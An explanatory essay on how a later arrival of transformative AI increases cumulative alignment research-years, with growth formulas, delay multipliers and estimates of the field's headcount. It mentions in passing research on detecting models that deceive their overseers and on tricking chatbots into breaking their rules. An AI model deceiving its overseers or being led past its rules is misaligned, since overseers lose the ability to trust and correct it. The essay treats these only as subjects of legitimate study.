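# How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the total amount of alignment research done before it

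## What a research-year is and why the arrival date matters

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and stay under human control, including systems far more capable than any now in use. How much of it people will have done before very powerful AI arrives depends heavily on the arrival date, because a growing field does most of its work late. For example, a field that starts with 100 full-time researchers and grows by 30 percent a year would do about 4,260 years of work over ten years, with about 2,500 of those in the last three. If powerful AI arrived three years later and the field kept growing at the same pace, the extra years would add about 5,500 more, bringing the total to roughly 9,760, more than double the ten-year figure.

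People who want AI development to slow down often make some version of this argument. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in July 2026 that delaying superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it creates. Thomas Larsen, who wrote an essay on the subject with Kokotajlo and four others, wanted the development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

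Akash (2022), in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, argued that a one-year delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. A commenter, Linch, doubted that this made buying time a good use of anyone's effort, because perhaps 30,000 people were pushing AI forward, a hundred times as many as were working on alignment. Another commenter, Emrik, replied that in a field of 300 equally productive people, each does about 0.3 percent of the work, so someone who gives up research to slow AI down breaks even by winning about one day of delay for each year spent trying. Emrik noted elsewhere that the case gets stronger if the field is growing. Linch answered that slowing AI down goes directly against the interests of the people building it, so it probably gets harder the more of them there are. This objection concerns how hard it is to win a delay. Working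 out the value of a delay is a separate problem that requires a unit of research and a point at which to stop counting.

### The unit and the end point

Some alignment researchers look inside neural networks to find out what the networks have learned. Others test training methods, look for ways to catch a model that deceives its overseers, or work on theory. It matters how much of this research happens before advanced AI arrives, because the research may be useless afterwards. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives one argument for this. A developer can build a harmful superintelligence without solving alignment, but building a safe one requires solving alignment as well, so careless developers have less to do in a race.

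The count stops when transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. More concretely, Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that itself caused such a transition, or if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 for roughly what it costs to employ people. AI-based surveillance or weapons could also qualify if their effects were large enough. Transformative AI doesn't have to be conscious or match people at everything.

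The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who read the definition imagine something much smaller. To correct them, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes caused by the Black Death or the two world wars.

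Other writers count up to a different event, such as superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which itself has several definitions. The choice can shift the date by years. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which collected answers in February 2026, defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual work. One respondent said the date would come one to three years sooner if the question covered only computer jobs. In the opening example, three more years raise the total from 4,260 to 9,760 research-years, so two people who agree about every future event could still differ by more than a factor of two over how much research will precede "advanced AI".

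The unit is less contentious, because statisticians settled on it long ago. In its summary of the Frascati Manual, the handbook governments follow when they measure research, the OECD explains why counting people fails. Counting only the staff of research establishments misses university teachers and postgraduates who do research part-time, while counting everyone who does any research gives part-time researchers the same weight as full-time ones. The solution is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE* defines as the hours people spend on research in a period divided by the hours of a normal full-time job over the same period. Official statistics still include both headcounts and FTEs, but Eurostat (2026) warns that headcounts are hard to compare between countries because some countries leave out external staff.

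A research-year is the work of one full-time equivalent (FTE) over a year. Suppose four members of a university group work on alignment full-time and the other six spend a third of their week on it. The group's headcount is ten, but its size is 6 FTE, so it does 12 research-years of work in two years.

Counting research-years also requires deciding which hours are research. The OECD summary counts work as research only if it resolves a question whose answer is not already apparent to someone who knows the field. By that standard, inventing a way to detect deception in a language model is research, but running an established safety test on each new release is not. Doctoral students count as researchers, but their supervisors' time counts only when they are directing a particular project. These rules matter more for alignment than for most subjects because much of the work happens inside companies,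 where the same engineer may both improve a product and study its failures.

FTE measures the size of a field at one moment, while cumulative effort is the total of all research-years done up to some date. The two are related as speed is to distance, so a field's present size is a poor guide to how much it has done. The field in the opening example has about 1,060 researchers in its tenth year. A field that had 1,060 researchers in every one of those ten years would have the same FTE at the end, but it would have done 10,600 research-years, about two and a half times as many as the field in the example. The steady field would also gain much less from waiting, since three more years would add 30 percent to its total.

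### Probabilities of catastrophe

From here on, a catastrophe probability means someone's estimate of the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate it, so the estimate is a judgement that depends on that person's assumptions.

In the February 2026 survey, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not restrict the cause to AI, and one respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war. It also did not specify when AGI would arrive or how much alignment research would come first, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about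 both, if they considered them at all.

Two people can give the same estimate of AI risk, say 25 percent, while making very different assumptions. One expects transformative AI in 2030 and thinks alignment is fairly easy. The other expects it in 2045 and thinks alignment is very hard, but that an enormous field will be working on it by then. If both learned that the true date was 2037, the first should become more hopeful and the second less hopeful. In the survey, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the answers. Either most respondents were not reasoning from the amount of research, or their other disagreements had a much larger effect on their answers.

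Karnofsky made a related complaint in 2016, that people who forecast AI progress off the cuff in surveys may project past progress forward and forget that funding and the number of researchers are growing quickly. People can just as easily make this mistake about alignment, by assuming that the field will achieve as little in the coming years as it has so far.

Assumptions about future research can greatly change an estimate of AI risk. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 10 percent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that Ord's estimate already allows for a large future effort to prevent one. The same paper guesses that the risk would be 50 percent for a superintelligence built in 2022, when researchers had done only a little alignment work, and perhaps 90 percent or more if they had done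 none. The paper acknowledges that these are rough guesses. Ord's 10 percent and the paper's 50 percent are not competing estimates, because they assume different amounts of alignment research.

A better practice is to give a probability of doom for each possible arrival date. Bostrom (2026) does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which models when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* picks out two of the inputs: the probability of doom if the launch happens now, and the rate at which alignment progress lowers that probability as the launch moves later. For some settings, launching at once is optimal in these models even when the probability of doom from launching now is 95 percent. This approach makes the assumption about research explicit. But the modeller chooses the rate of decline, and that choice determines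 how much a later date improves safety.

Some surveys also have respondents assume that the AI will be built. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one such survey, objecting to this and other premises, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Answers based on that assumption will be higher than answers that allow for the AI never arriving, so the two should not be averaged together.

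### From a later date to a lower risk

The argument that a later arrival makes catastrophe less likely has four links:

1. Transformative AI arrives later than it would have.
2. More research-years accumulate before it does.
3. Those research-years produce more useful research.
4. The additional research lowers the probability of catastrophe.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. An agreement to slow down may not delay advanced AI at all if it binds only the companies that sign it and the rest carry on. A later forecast is also different from a later arrival date. A forecaster who moves an estimate from 2030 to 2033 has not postponed AI's arrival, but can use the same arithmetic to work out how much more research to expect.

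More time normally means more research-years, but how many more depends on what happens to the field in the meantime. If hiring in the opening example had stopped after the tenth year, the three extra years would have added about 3,180 research-years, and the total would have risen by three quarters instead of more than doubling. If funders had lost interest because AI seemed to have stalled, the gain would have been even smaller.

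It is harder to say whether the extra work is useful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives reasons on both sides. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, and each may get less done as the field becomes crowded. But a large field can split a problem up and work on the parts in parallel, and its best people will probably be better than the best people in a small one. Late work may also be more relevant, because researchers can by then experiment on something close to the systems that will matter, where earlier researchers had to guess. The paper's guess, which it does not derive, is that these effects roughly cancel out, so that each year of delay lowers the risk by about one percentage point, starting from 50%. Because this rate is per calendar year, a year with 300 researchers counts as much as a year with 3,000, which is right only if the growth of the field and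 the diminishing returns offset each other.

Useful research lowers the risk only if it reaches the people building the AI and addresses the catastrophe in question. Linch, in the discussion of Akash's post, expected every major company to adopt an alignment method that was as easy to install as a free software package. Companies would be much less likely to adopt a method that made their product slower or weaker than its rivals. Some catastrophes also do not come from misaligned AI. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. An AI that faithfully did what its owners wanted would suit such a regime. More years of alignment research cannot do much to reduce the part of someone's 25 percent that comes from cases like that.

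Delaying advanced AI could reduce the risk from AI by more than it reduces overall risk, because other dangers continue in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* finds that steady risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, are almost negligible. They total about 0.003 percent a year, roughly one three-hundredth of the amount by which it estimates a year of alignment research reduces risk. The risk from dangerous new technologies other than AI is much larger. Drawing on Ord's figures, the paper puts it at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence that arrived early might help prevent those dangers.

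## How cumulative effort grows when arrival is later

The opening example added up ten separate years of work. A formula can handle other growth rates and other dates, and it starts from headcount. Let N₀ be the number of full-time researchers today and t the number of years from now. If the field grows steadily, its size at time t is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(gt)

where e is about 2.718 and g is the growth rate in continuous form, g = ln(1 + r). For growth of 30 percent a year, g is 0.262. It is a little smaller than 0.30 because the field grows all year round, and people who join in March make it slightly bigger by the time the April recruits arrive.

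Each short stretch of time adds the headcount multiplied by the length of the stretch, so the total is the integral of N(t). Suppose that the field has always grown at its present rate, however far back one looks. Cumulative effort at an arrival date T years from now is then

C(T) = ∫ N₀ · e^(gt) dt, from t = −∞ to t = T, = (N₀/g) · e^(gT)

No field has an infinite past, but the early years add so little work that they barely change the total. At 30 percent annual growth, work done more than twenty years ago makes up about half a percent of all work done to date.

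Since N₀ · e^(gT) is the headcount at time T, the total always equals the current headcount multiplied by 1/g years. With annual growth of 20 percent, 1/g is 5.5 years; at 30 percent it is 3.8 years, and at 40 percent it is 3.0 years. A field of 100 people that has always grown by 30 percent a year has therefore done about 380 research-years, and when it reaches 1,000 people it will have done about 3,800.

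Real hiring is less steady than this. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how such fluctuations affect cumulative production in manufacturing, where unit costs tend to fall as cumulative production rises. If yearly production grows at a steady average rate with random ups and downs, cumulative production grows at about the same rate but more smoothly. At 30 percent growth, their approximation implies that the yearly swings in the growth of cumulative production are a little over a third as large as those in the growth of yearly production. One bad hiring year in alignment would therefore have little effect on the cumulative total.

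### The share of the last years and the delay multiplier

To find how much of the work falls in the last k years, subtract the total at T − k from the total at T, then divide by the total at T. Both N₀ and T cancel, leaving

share in the last k years = 1 − e^(−gk) = 1 − (1 + r)^(−k)

The delay multiplier comes from dividing the total at the later date by the total at the earlier one. For a delay of d years,

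C(T + d) / C(T) = e^(gd) = (1 + r)^d

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Share in last 3 years | Share in last 5 years | Multiplier, 3-year delay | Multiplier, 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 42% | 60% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 54% | 73% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 64% | 81% | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives the shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. This shortcut works well for the few percent a year typical of energy use, but at 40 percent a year it gives 1.75 years instead of 2.1.

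When the number of alignment researchers grows exponentially, if advanced AI arrives one doubling time later, the total research done before it roughly doubles, as does the headcount, because each doubling adds about as much research as everything before it. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* illustrates this with the story of the chessboard, which has one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The fourth square gets eight grains, one more than the first three combined.

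Because T has dropped out, the last five years account for the same share of all the research whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made a version of this point famous in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, where he observed that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived were alive at the time. Wang and Barabási (2021) repeat the figure in *Big Science* almost sixty years later, and it still holds because steady growth keeps it constant. Today in Science History reproduces another version, which says that scientists looking back at the end of their careers will find that 80 to 90 percent of all scientific work was done during those careers.

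Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, put the doubling time of scientific manpower and literature at 10 to 15 years. With a doubling time of 15 years, a 45-year career covers three doublings, and about 88 percent of all the work done by the end of that career was done during it. A field growing 30 percent a year doubles three times in about eight years, so those eight years contain the same share of its work.

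A short delay would increase the total amount of research by a far smaller percentage in science as a whole than in alignment. *A Century of Science* (2017) found that the number of publishing scholars doubled every 11 years between 1900 and 2015, or grew about 6.5 percent a year. At that rate, three more years would raise the cumulative total by only 21 percent. The two world wars interrupted this growth, so even the longest record of this kind is not quite exponential throughout.

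Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal over long delays. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully takes over AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It lists the extra time for money, researchers and knowledge to compound as an advantage of the later dates. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and finds it "not implausible" that a similar pace could last another 10 to 20 years. If alignment research grew at those rates, moving the date from 2027 to 2035 would multiply cumulative effort by 2.1 at 10 percent growth and by 6.0 at 25 percent. Moving it to 2045 would multiply cumulative effort by 5.6 and 56 respectively.

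Forethought also warns that the movement could fizzle out or lose its money, and suggests using a lower growth rate to account for this. The lower rate gives the right average, but the average can differ from the typical outcome. With a 5 percent chance of collapse each year, the field would survive 18 years in only 40 percent of cases. The average would come mostly from those cases, where the field had grown very large.

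A short delay adds work from everyone in the field at the time of arrival, so its value depends on the field's size then rather than today. By Emrik's break-even rule, someone who gives up ten years of research in a field that stays at 300 people must delay arrival by about twelve days. If the field instead grows by 30 percent a year, it will have about 4,100 people by the end of the ten years, and a delay of 21 hours is enough.

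### Counting only the work still to come

The multipliers in the table include everything the field has ever done. A funder who wants to know how much work will follow from now on would leave the past out, and so would someone who thinks early alignment research has taught us almost nothing about today's systems. The integral then starts at t = 0 instead of in the distant past:

F(T) = (N₀/g) · (e^(gT) − 1)

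This is the formula Bartlett derived for how much of a resource people will use up if their consumption keeps growing. For 100 researchers, 30 percent growth and ten years, it gives about 4,870 research-years. The opening example gave 4,260 because it held the headcount fixed within each year and raised it only at the end of the year. Both methods give the same ratios, so the choice doesn't affect any multiplier.

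Leaving out past work makes a delay look much more valuable when arrival is near. Moving arrival from two years away to five multiplies future work by 3.4 at 20 percent growth, 3.9 at 30 percent and 4.6 at 40 percent. With past work included, the table's figures for a three-year delay are 1.7, 2.2 and 2.7.

A three-year delay, from two years to five, would nearly quadruple the remaining work, and the extra time contributes more to that increase than the field's growth does. A field that stayed the same size would do 2.5 times as much work in five years as in two. Growth multiplies that 2.5 by a further 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the rate.

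For later dates the comparison reverses, and a delay multiplies the growing field's total work by more than the steady field's. In the opening example, adding three years to ten multiplied the growing field's work by 2.3 and the steady field's by only 1.3. With arrival that far off, the work already done is so small next to the work to come that counting it makes little difference, and the growing field's multiplier is close to the 2.2 in the table.

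The formula also works backwards. Bartlett wanted to know when a resource of known size would run out, and solved for the time. For alignment, the same algebra gives the number of years the field needs to do R more research-years:

T = (1/g) · ln(gR/N₀ + 1)

A field of 100 people growing at 30 percent a year would need 12.6 years to do another 10,000 research-years of work. Doing 100,000 would take 21.2 years, less than nine years longer. Without growth, the same amounts would take 100 and 1,000 years. As long as growth continues, even a bad mistake about the amount of work required moves the finishing date by only a few years, though that could still be enough to push it past the arrival of advanced AI.

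### When the past does not fit the curve

Assuming that past research grew exponentially without a break and ignoring past research altogether are both special cases. The general case needs one more quantity, S, which is the number of research-years already done divided by today's headcount. S is the number of years the present field would take to repeat everything done so far. If 500 people work in the field now and 5,000 research-years have already been done, S is 10 years.

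The total at time T is then N₀ multiplied by S + (e^(gT) − 1)/g. Dividing the total at the later date by the total at the earlier one gives the general delay multiplier:

M = [S + (e^(g(T + d)) − 1)/g] / [S + (e^(gT) − 1)/g]

When S = 0, this multiplier covers only future work. When S = 1/g, the value implied by unbroken exponential growth, it reduces to (1 + r)^d, which doesn't depend on the arrival date. For any other value of S, the multiplier does depend on the arrival date, and past work affects it most when that date is near.

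A field that grows by 21 percent a year from now on will do 2.4 years' worth of work at its current size if AI arrives in two years, and 8.4 if it arrives in five. If the field has also grown at that rate throughout its past, the work already done, S, is 5.2 years, so the later arrival raises the total from about 7.7 to 13.6, a multiplier of 1.77. If S is instead 10 years, the total rises from 12.4 to 18.4, and the multiplier falls to 1.48.

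The delay adds the same amount of work in both cases, equal to about 5.9 years of research at today's headcount. A larger stock of past work, S, reduces only the proportional increase, so S can be ignored when calculating the number of extra research-years.

S, the research done so far measured in years of work at today's headcount, can easily reach 10. It would be 10 if the field had grown in a straight line from nobody to its present size over twenty years, because average headcount over that period would be half of today's. S is lower if much of the growth was recent. If the field had doubled every year until now, S would be only 1.4. With 21 percent growth from here on, moving arrival from two years away to five would then multiply the total research done before arrival by 2.5.

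Researchers who study manufacturing often face this problem because their data usually begin long after production does. For each of 51 products and technologies, Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing early output by dividing production in the first recorded year by its growth rate. This assumes the same unbroken exponential growth, counted in yearly steps. The method adds less than three years' worth of output at the first recorded year's level for solar panels, whose production grew very fast, but roughly 125 years' worth for milk, whose production grew by about 0.8 percent a year. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that such a correction may or may not be meaningful.

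In the paper's data, cumulative production also grows at nearly the same rate as yearly production for most of the products. This supports the exponential formula less than it seems to, because the method for filling in the early years forces the two rates to match at the start. For alignment, it would be better to add up the research done in the early years from records, where they exist, than to infer it from the growth rate, and there aren't many years to add up.

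### A jump in the growth rate

Suppose the field has always grown by 20 percent a year and funders now raise this to 50 percent. After five years, its headcount will be 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 times as large, but cumulative effort will be only about four times as large.

If the field grew by 20 percent a year in the past, S is 5.5 years. Five years of growth at 50 percent add (1.5^5 − 1)/ln 1.5, or 16.3 years of work at today's headcount, which raises the total from 5.5 to 21.7, a factor of 4.0. If the field had always grown by 50 percent, S would be 2.5 years, and the same five years would multiply the total by 7.6. A field that grew more slowly in the past has done more work relative to its current size, so new work takes longer to outweigh it.

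Total research always grows by a smaller factor than headcount. After ten years, headcount would be 58 times today's level and total research 26 times. In the long run, the growth factor for total research approaches about 45 percent of the factor for headcount. That percentage is the ratio of the old continuous growth rate to the new one.

Fourfold is still well above the 2.5-fold the field would have reached at its old pace. At 20 percent growth, it would have needed about 7.6 years to reach the same total, so the faster hiring adds as many research-years as a delay of just over two and a half years. The two can be compared in the same units, though which is easier to achieve is a practical question.

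The jump in growth also increases the effect of a delay. At the old growth rate, moving arrival from two years away to five would have multiplied total research by 1.7. With growth of 50 percent a year from today, it multiplies the total by 2.5. The simple formula, (1 + r)^d, gives 3.4, which is too high because it applies the new growth rate to past years as well.

After a slowdown, cumulative effort grows faster than headcount. If a field that had always grown by 30 percent a year dropped to 10 percent today, its headcount would rise by only 61 percent over the next five years, but its cumulative effort would reach 2.7 times today's level. The field has done so little work relative to its current size that even a nearly stagnant workforce adds to the total quickly. For a while, then, cumulative effort is a poor measure of the field's health.

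### When growth levels off

Growth of 30 percent a year can't go on indefinitely. At that rate, a field of 100 people would include everyone on Earth in about 69 years. Price made the same point about science in general. In a passage quoted by Today in Science History, he said that another hundredfold increase in the number of scientists would mean two for every man, woman, child and dog. Long before growth reaches such limits, a field runs short of money, experienced people to train newcomers, or people who want the job.

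The usual model for this is an S-shaped curve, the most common kind of growth curve in the forecasting studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed. In its simplest form, the logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to how full the field is. If K is the largest headcount the field can reach, and A = K/N₀ − 1, then

N(t) = K / (1 + A · e^(−gt))

and cumulative effort, past work included, is

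C(T) = (K/g) · ln(1 + e^(gT)/A)

Here g is the rate at which the field would grow without a ceiling. While the field is small, the result is almost the same as for exponential growth.

If the field of 100 people has a ceiling of 1,000 and would grow 30 percent a year without it, moving arrival from two years away to five doubles the total, close to the 2.2 in the table. Moving arrival from ten years away to thirteen, when the field is already at 60 percent of its ceiling, multiplies the total by 1.6. Moving it from twenty years to twenty-three multiplies the total by only 1.25, because the field is nearly full by then and the delay adds just three years of work by slightly under 1,000 people.

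However, the three extra years add more research-years when the delay comes later, about 660 in the first case, 2,080 in the second and 2,900 in the third. The increase shrinks only as a share of the total, which is already large by then.

A higher ceiling on the field's size postpones this slowdown. If the field can grow to 10,000 people, moving arrival from ten years away to thirteen still doubles the total, and moving it from twenty to twenty-three multiplies it by 1.5. The timing also depends on the shape of the growth curve. Growth slows earlier on a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped but asymmetric, than on a logistic one. By the time a field has grown from 10 percent of its ceiling to 37 percent, its growth rate has fallen by more than half on a Gompertz curve and by less than a third on a logistic one.

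Price argued that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. For alignment, that would be six to eleven years at the growth rates in the table. On a logistic curve, a field grows from roughly a quarter of its ceiling to three quarters in three doubling times. Going from 10 percent to 90 percent takes more than six, so the rule depends on where one thinks the change begins and ends.

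Predicting the ceiling is harder. Price believed that science in the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe had begun growing more slowly than before around 1950, and he expected a virtual breakdown 30 to 45 years later. An article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology treats the continued growth of world science as a refutation of his forecasts. But in a 1965 paper he had expected growth in developing countries to keep the world total doubling at its usual rate, so the later figures count against him less than the article suggests. A single field can stop growing while science as a whole continues to grow. The number of physics doctorates that American universities awarded each year rose exponentially for decades, stopped growing around 1970, and was about the same twenty years later.

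## How well the field's size and growth rate are known

The growth rates used so far, 20 to 40 percent a year, rest on very little data. Much of it comes from one person, Stephen McAleese, who counted the people working on AI safety in 2022 and again in September 2025. The large AI companies don't publish the size of their safety staff, so outsiders have to estimate it.

For the 2025 count, McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list organisations that do technical AI safety research, then guessed how many FTE worked on safety at each from its staff page, LinkedIn entries and recent output. The list had 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and a total of 604 FTE. A second list, covering policy, governance and advocacy, had about 500 FTE. Exponential curves fitted to the technical list for 2010 to 2025 gave growth of 24 percent a year in organisations and 21 percent in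 FTE.

Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment research because it also includes people who test models for dangerous abilities and people who harden them against attack. Policy staff fall outside alignment research altogether, so 604 is the more useful of the two totals here.

### Two headcounts, three years apart

In 2022, McAleese estimated the technical field at about 300 FTE and the non-technical field at about 100. Growth from 300 to 604 in three years is 26 percent a year, compared with the fitted 21 percent. The fitted rate is lower partly because the curve covers fifteen years, and the field grew slowly for the first ten. Including the non-technical field, the total rose from 400 to 1,100, or 40 percent a year. Using that rate is one way to reach the top of the range, but much of the increase has nothing to do with alignment research.

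The curve fitted to the 2022 count grew 28 percent a year and implied 484 technical FTE for 2025. The new count found 604, a quarter more, mostly because the curve started too low, so the gap is weak evidence that the field grew faster than 28 percent a year. Working back from 484 at that rate puts the curve at about 230 FTE in 2022, when McAleese counted 300. The same growth from 300 would have given about 630 in 2025, slightly more than the new count.

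The gap between 230 and 300 probably comes from about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. McAleese found them by going through recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post alignment work. A curve built from organisations could not include them. The 2025 list consists almost entirely of organisations, so a fairer comparison might leave these people out of the earlier total. Growth would then be from 220 to 604, or 40 percent a year.

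But the first list also missed organisations that already existed. It had 20 in the technical category, whereas the 2025 list has about 40 that were founded in 2022 or earlier. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from better searching.

Other people's estimates for 2022 were lower still, and several put the technical field at 100 to 200 people. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on existential risk from AI in any capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. Growth to 604 was 59 percent a year if the technical field had 150 people in 2022, and 15 percent if it had 400. Uncertainty about the 2022 headcount alone is therefore enough to put the growth rate above or below the range of 20 to 40 percent.

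### What the fitted 21 percent measures

McAleese did not have yearly headcounts for each organisation, so the 2025 model uses an organisation's present size for every year since its founding. For example, Google DeepMind has 30 FTE on the list, and the model uses that figure even for 2010, the year the company was founded.

One reader of the count, who had been in the field in 2015, recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research then, while the model estimated about 50. McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. Another reader pointed out that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the old version to over 100 in the new one. The old version had assumed that each organisation grew linearly from zero to its present size, which gives much lower estimates for the early years.

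Because the model holds each organisation's size constant, it includes only the growth that comes from founding new organisations. If ten laboratories had all opened in 2015 and each had doubled in size every three years since, the model would show no growth after 2015. At their present sizes, the listed organisations that existed in 2022 total about 400 FTE, a third more than McAleese counted at the time. Starting from that higher figure, the field has grown by only about 15 percent a year since 2022.

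The assumption overstates the field's size in the early years, so it makes the fitted growth rate too low and the estimate of all past research too high. Both errors lower the delay multiplier, so 21 percent is better treated as a low estimate than a central one.

McAleese noted that the straight-line assumption doesn't fit some organisations, which grow quickly and then stay the same size for years. Leaving out organisations that closed and were forgotten would also make the early field look too small and its growth too fast. The 2025 list does include three organisations that closed in 2024, with 25 FTE in total.

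McAleese's graphs also flatten at the end. One reader wondered whether growth was already levelling off, but the simpler explanation is that McAleese made the count in September, before all of the year's new organisations had appeared. New groups are also easy to miss. A reader who compared the two versions found that McAleese's revisions to past years were all upwards, as would happen if each new search found people who had already been working for years. Extrapolating from this, the reader suggested that the latest count was too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to the change of method and partly to a longer list.

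### The people a list of organisations misses

A count that always includes the same fraction of the field gives the right growth rate, even if that fraction is small. If McAleese found 60 percent of researchers in both years, the true headcounts were about 500 and 1,000, and growth was still 26 percent a year. The delay multiplier would also stay the same, but a delay would add two thirds more research-years than McAleese's counts imply.

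The growth estimate is wrong if the fraction of the field that McAleese found changed between 2022 and 2025. True growth would have been 39 percent a year if that fraction fell from 80 to 60 percent, and 15 percent if it rose from 60 to 80 percent.

The fraction is especially uncertain at the large AI companies. McAleese's list has 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a business data firm, which searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure.

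Much of that difference comes from definitions. Glass.ai included people who secure AI tools or keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, temporary fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Under the OECD's rule that research must resolve an open question, many of these people would count as a fraction of an FTE or not at all. But Mint also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and declined to supply better ones. Anthropic argued that its safety work was spread across all its main teams, in which case a search for job titles would miss it.

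Replacing McAleese's number for these companies with Glass.ai's would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890. Anthropic is large enough that even small disagreements about who counts as an alignment researcher change the total noticeably. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on its stock-market filing. Counting another 1 percent of them as alignment researchers would add 53 FTE, or nearly 9 percent of McAleese's worldwide total.

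University researchers are even harder to count, because a professor who studies how language models fail may never use the word "safety". A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, told McAleese that the group had about 18 technical FTE, while the list gave 10. The same person thought the list left out many Chinese groups, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. There is also overcounting, mostly on the policy list. That list counts 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to transformative AI.

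Conference papers suggest that the part of the field outside the lists has been growing faster than the part inside. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. It labelled 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety and 744 from 2025, a fifteenfold rise. Over the same three years, McAleese's headcount doubled and the conferences grew by a factor of 2.5. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026.

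Paper counts are a poor guide to research-years, though. A university group that spends four months tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, and then moves on to something else, produces a safety paper from a small fraction of its time. Some of these researchers would have done similar work anyway on whatever models were current, without anyone classing it as AI safety. Headcount can't have risen fifteenfold, but the fifteenfold rise in papers makes it likely that McAleese's lists covered a smaller fraction of the field in 2025 than in 2022, and so that true growth was above 26 percent.

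### Whether growth sped up in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026, so the evidence for this year comes from training programmes and funding. The most striking figures are about how many people want to join the field, which makes this evidence easy to misread.

MATS is a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year from would-be fellows and 2.2-fold from mentors, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold. In three years at those rates, fellow applications would rise almost sixfold, while the number of working researchers would not quite double. Kidd attributed the gap to a shortage of training programmes and of people to found new organisations. His 25 percent growth rate for research talent is close to McAleese's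 figures, but Kidd also supplied data for the 2025 count, so the two may not be independent.

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, as Kidd noted in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, because applications grew faster than places. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7 percent. The number of applicants is more than three times McAleese's estimate of the entire technical field, but most applicants did not get an offer, and some will have applied to several programmes.

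Fellowship places are a better indicator than applications, and they increased in 2026. MATS added an autumn cohort to its summer and winter ones. Each cohort has about 120 fellows, so MATS can now train around 360 a year instead of 240. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside safety researchers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Organisers expected a total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical programmes in 2026.

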